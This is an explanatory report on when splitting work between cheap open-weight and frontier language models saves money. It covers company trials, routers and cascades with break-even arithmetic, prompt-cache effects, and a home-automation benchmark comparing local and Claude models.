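Uber has the best evidence on quality, because it tests both kinds of model every week on its own work. When it compared code reviews, the most expensive open-weight model cost 30 cents per review, while frontier models cost from 50 cents to $2.50. But cheaper models can't account for all of Uber's savings. Its cost per request fell by 34% and its cost per session by 52%, so the average session also used about 27% fewer requests. Uber had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium, cached more prompts and compacted any context above 400,000 tokens.

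### Trials without published results

In August, the software tools company SmartBear was testing where open-weight models such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 would make financial sense (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). If the results were good, it would start sending some of its prompts to these models. Fitz Nowlan, the vice president of AI and architecture, who was running the trial, gave tool calls that move a request through a workflow as one example of suitable work. SmartBear had spent the previous eighteen months finding out what was useful without worrying much about cost, so it had real requests to test on.

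Tanium, a cybersecurity company, was testing Inkling, an open-weight model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. It had found that Inkling performed about as well as proprietary models on some tasks. Smartsheet, which makes work management software, was exploring open-weight models but favoured frontier ones for now.

In the NPR story *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), published by Michigan Public, Victor Su-Ortiz of MiniMax says cheaper models perform just as well on many repetitive tasks. This is weak evidence because Su-Ortiz markets such models, although the tasks are the same sort that Lindy moved.

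None of these accounts describes a company that switched to an open-weight model and then went back. Some companies have probably done so, but they have little reason to announce it.

### Rules, routers and cascades

The usual way to divide work is to send routine requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a frontier model. The cheap model is often open-weight, but it can also be a small proprietary model.

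The simplest method is a fixed rule in the deployer's program. An insurer might send all incoming post to DeepSeek V4 Flash for sorting and all disputed claims to Claude Fable 5.2. The rule costs nothing to run, but an unusually difficult letter goes to the same model as the rest of the post.

A learned router is a model that reads each request and predicts whether the cheaper model can handle it. Training one requires past requests and a record of how well each model did on them. The router adds a small cost and a short delay to every request.

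A cascade sends each request to the cheap model first. A check, such as a set of automatic tests, another model or a person, then either accepts the answer or passes the request to the frontier model. The check has more information than a router does, because it can examine an actual answer. But hard requests take longer because they go through both models, and an agent must not issue a refund or send an email until the check has approved that action.

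### When a cascade saves money

Let c be the cost of a cheap attempt, v the cost of the check, F the cost of a frontier attempt, and a the share of cheap answers that the check accepts. The average cost of a cascade is

c + v + (1 − a)F

Sending everything to the frontier model costs F, so the cascade saves money when

c + v < aF

Trying the cheaper model first saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than the frontier calls they avoid. For the earlier pair of models, which cost $0.10 and $1.00 per attempt, more than 15% of answers must pass if an automatic check costs $0.05 per answer. If a person spends 20 seconds checking each answer, at $0.28 per answer, more than 38% must pass.

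Whether dividing work between models saves money depends on their cost per task, not their list prices. In Artificial Analysis' tests of August and September, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67. If GLM-5.3 answers first and GPT-6 Astra redoes the rejected answers, 41% of GLM-5.3's answers must be accepted to break even with using GPT-6 Astra alone, even if checking them is free. With GLM-5.3-Flash, which cost $0.09 per task, the share falls to 5%.

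The condition counts the cost of model calls but not the cost of mistakes. Suppose, as before, that the cheap model is right 80% of the time and the frontier model 92%. The check accepts 95% of the cheap model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so it accepts 80% of all answers and the cascade costs 35 cents per task. The remaining requests, which go to the frontier model, are mostly hard, and it might get only 70% of them right. The cascade then succeeds on 90% of tasks, two points fewer than the frontier model alone, and costs 65 cents less per task. The cascade is the better choice if a failure costs less than $32.50.

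If the check accepts 60% of wrong answers instead of 20%, the cost falls further, to 27 cents, but 12% of all tasks end with a wrong answer that the check has approved.

### What misrouting costs

A router that costs r per request and sends a share a of requests to the cheap model saves money when r < a(F − c), where F and c are the costs per request of the frontier and cheap models. This condition is easy to meet because the deployer pays for only one attempt at each request. The main risk is sending requests to the wrong model.

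Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests are hard, and only the frontier model can handle them. A perfect, free router would cut the bill from $1,000 to $280. If the router misjudges a tenth of each kind, 80 easy requests go to the frontier model and 20 hard ones go to the cheap model. The bill rises only to $334, but if each of the 20 failures costs $20, the total is $734. The mistakes eliminate almost two-thirds of the saving, and most of that loss does not appear on the host's invoice.

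A router's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value because its two kinds of mistake have such different costs. In this example, sending an easy request to the frontier model wastes 90 cents, while sending a hard one to the cheap model costs about $19. The router should therefore send any request of uncertain difficulty to the frontier model.

### What switching models does to the cache

Changing model partway through a job loses the cache, just as changing host does.

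The earlier 40-turn agent, running on Claude Fable 5.2, might reach an easy step when its context holds 50,000 tokens. Fable would read 48,000 of those tokens from the cache, and the step would cost about 5 cents, including 500 tokens of output. Moving the step to Kimi K3.1 Pro would raise the cost to about 10.5 cents, even though Kimi's list prices are a quarter of Fable's, because Kimi would have to process all 50,000 tokens as fresh input.

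Kimi then has its own cache, and each later step costs about 3 cents less than on Fable. If the agent stays on Kimi, the switch pays off from the third step. If it goes back to Fable, Fable must process everything added in the meantime, and the switch takes about eight steps to pay off. If Fable's cache has expired by then, rebuilding it for the original history adds nearly 50 cents.

A router that chooses a model for every call could therefore raise the cost of a long job. It is safer to choose once, at the start of a conversation, or to hand a small task to a separate agent with its own short context. Sending a 5,000-token brief to Kimi costs only a cent in input charges. Uber similarly gives smaller tasks to subagents that run on cheaper models.

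### A home-automation system, one call at a time

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested fixed rules in Wactorz, an open-source system that controls lights, locks and other devices. Wactorz calls a model at five points:

- Intent: decide which of four kinds of request the user has made.
- Action: sort requests about managing the home, such as creating an automation, into categories.
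- Control: turn a command into instructions for particular devices.
- Planning: design an automation that will keep running, such as a light that follows a sensor.
- Code: write the Python program that the automation needs.

The benchmark has 280 cases based on a real house and a real office. Nine models each tried every case once. The seven open-weight models ran at 4-bit precision on one desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the share of correct results, with the number of cases in brackets.

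| Model | Intent (36) | Action (28) | Control (116) | Planning (50) | Code (50) | All | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50% | 71% | 34% | 8% | 24% | 33% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61% | 79% | 62% | 30% | 36% | 53% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92% | 93% | 51% | 52% | 38% | 58% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83% | 89% | 56% | 46% | 34% | 57% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92% | 96% | 82% | 50% | 80% | 79% | 0 |
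| Gemma 4 12B | 86% | 89% | 96% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92% | 96% | 95% | 88% | 80% | 91% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 93% | 93% | 82% | 94% | 90% | $3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 93% | 99% | 84% | 100% | 95% | $12.13 |

Gemma 4 26B and Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same overall score, but Gemma was better at recognising intent and Haiku at writing code. A deployer that looked only at the overall score would miss the chance to give each model the task it does better.

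Gemma 4 26B was significantly worse than the two Claude models only at coding. Sonnet 5 solved all ten coding cases that Gemma missed. Most of Gemma's failures involved a few of Wactorz's own unusual functions, such as subscribing to a device's messages. On control, the gap between Gemma and Sonnet was not quite statistically significant, but Sonnet was right in all five cases where the two differed, so testing more cases might well show a real difference.

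### Acting on the wrong device

Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B had similar overall control scores, 56% and 51%, but failed in opposite ways. Of the 116 control cases, 39 asked for a device that the building didn't have, and the right response was to do nothing. Gemma 4 E2B acted on 87% of these requests, for example by switching on something else. Qwen3.5 4B did nothing in response to 73% of the valid commands.

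Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list of instructions in all 116 cases. It scored 34% because an empty list was the correct answer only for the impossible requests.

Across all models, 76% of the instructions issued for impossible requests named a real device in the building, so constrained decoding would have prevented few of the unwanted actions. Anyone deploying a model to control a lock or a heater therefore needs to test how often it acts when it shouldn't, as well as how often it carries out a valid command.

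### Which calls were worth paying for

Kasnesis and colleagues calculated the results of assigning different models to the five points.

| Assignment | Correct | Cost of 280 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 for everything | 95.4% | $12.13 |
| Sonnet 5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 93.9% | $2.15 |
| Haiku 4.5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 92.5% | $0.56 |
| Best local model at each point | 91.8% | 0 |
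| Gemma 4 26B for everything | 90.7% | 0 |

Using Sonnet only for planning and code cut the cost by 82% and lowered the score by 1.5 points. The saving was large because control calls accounted for 81% of Sonnet's cost. Each control call includes a list of every device in the building and averages about 28,000 input tokens. A mid-sized local model handled these calls almost as well as Sonnet.

Reordering the prompt might have saved much of this money without changing the model. Wactorz puts the user's request before the device list, so a cache can't match the list from one request to the next. With the list first, repeated requests could have read most of those tokens from the cache. However, Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes, and commands in an ordinary home are often further apart than that, so the cache would usually have expired.

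Choosing the best local model at each point gained only three cases out of 280 over using Gemma 4 26B throughout. The team picked those models using the same cases it scored them on, so even this small gain may be due to chance.

The team also ran the system in one building. A person judged whether it had done what the user asked, had done nothing else and had told the truth about it. The system succeeded in 40 of 46 cases when it used a frontier model for everything, at a cost of $2.47. It succeeded in 39 when it used the frontier model only for planning and code, at $0.70, and in 36 when it used only local models. The frontier model made some mistakes that the local ones avoided. For example, when a user asked for the lights to turn on when the living room door opened, the frontier model switched on every light in the house, while the local models replied that the door had no sensor.

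The live trial also exposed problems the benchmark had missed. Two automations failed because a Wactorz function always returned an empty result, even though the model's code was correct. Several other requests never reached the coding step because Wactorz matched them to a ready-made program. A model's coding skill therefore matters less in real use than the benchmark suggests.

This is a small study, with one building in the live trial and one judge who knew which models were in use. With 46 cases, the differences between the three set-ups could be due to chance. The team did not compare its fixed rules with a learned router. Using local models also means buying and powering a machine. The mixed set-up saved about 4 cents per live request, so a $4,000 machine would need roughly 100,000 requests to pay for itself.

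### What the savings are compared with

Fortune (2026) recommends dividing work between frontier and open-weight models, and says this saves 60% to 90% on most workloads. Such a figure means little unless the company reporting it says which model it used before, at what effort setting, and whether it could have used a cheaper proprietary model instead.

Falling prices make comparisons over time especially misleading. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September conference credited cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as open-weight models, with controlling their costs. On the Artificial Analysis index, a company that moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol would have cut its cost per task by 64% in about two months. A company that switched to an open-weight model over the same period can credit the switch only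 with savings beyond that.

A fair test runs the old and new arrangements on the same requests in the same week, at current prices. It also counts the time spent setting up the new model, rewriting prompts and checking results. Tanium's chief technology officer, Harman Kaur, told Kulp that open-weight models require many early decisions about hosting and which uses to start with.

### Reasons other than cost

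Some companies choose an open-weight model to keep control of their data. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat system that switches between open-weight and proprietary models according to how sensitive the task is. 机器之心 reports that customer data never goes to an outside frontier model. Under such a rule, a better score or a lower price would not make a frontier model an option for that data.

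Some American companies avoid Chinese models because of concerns about regulation and privacy, although American hosts also offer these models. AT&T studies Chinese models but runs American ones such as Gemma and Llama, according to Tan. Kaur thought Chinese open-weight models tended to perform better but wasn't sure that Tanium should offer them to customers.

Licences can also rule out a proprietary model. JPMorgan removed Claude from the tools available to its Hong Kong staff because of the wording of Anthropic's licence, according to Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026). Goldman Sachs had made a similar decision.

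A proprietary model can also become unavailable at short notice. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that some developers had already built applications on Claude Fable 5 when it went off the market in June. Markus said in iTiger's *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* that one reason for trying several open-weight models was to avoid being "beholden to any one solution". Nowlan was also concerned that a model developer might launch a product competing with SmartBear's.

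A company can keep using an open-weight model it has downloaded, but most companies still need a host to run the largest ones. In August, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to sell Kimi K3 through their clouds, and was reportedly asking for as much as 30% of the revenue (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Moonshot and NVIDIA Talks Show Chinese AI Models Moving Into the Enterprise*). Such deals would let companies buy the model from a supplier they already use, though the cloud providers might raise their prices to cover Moonshot's share.
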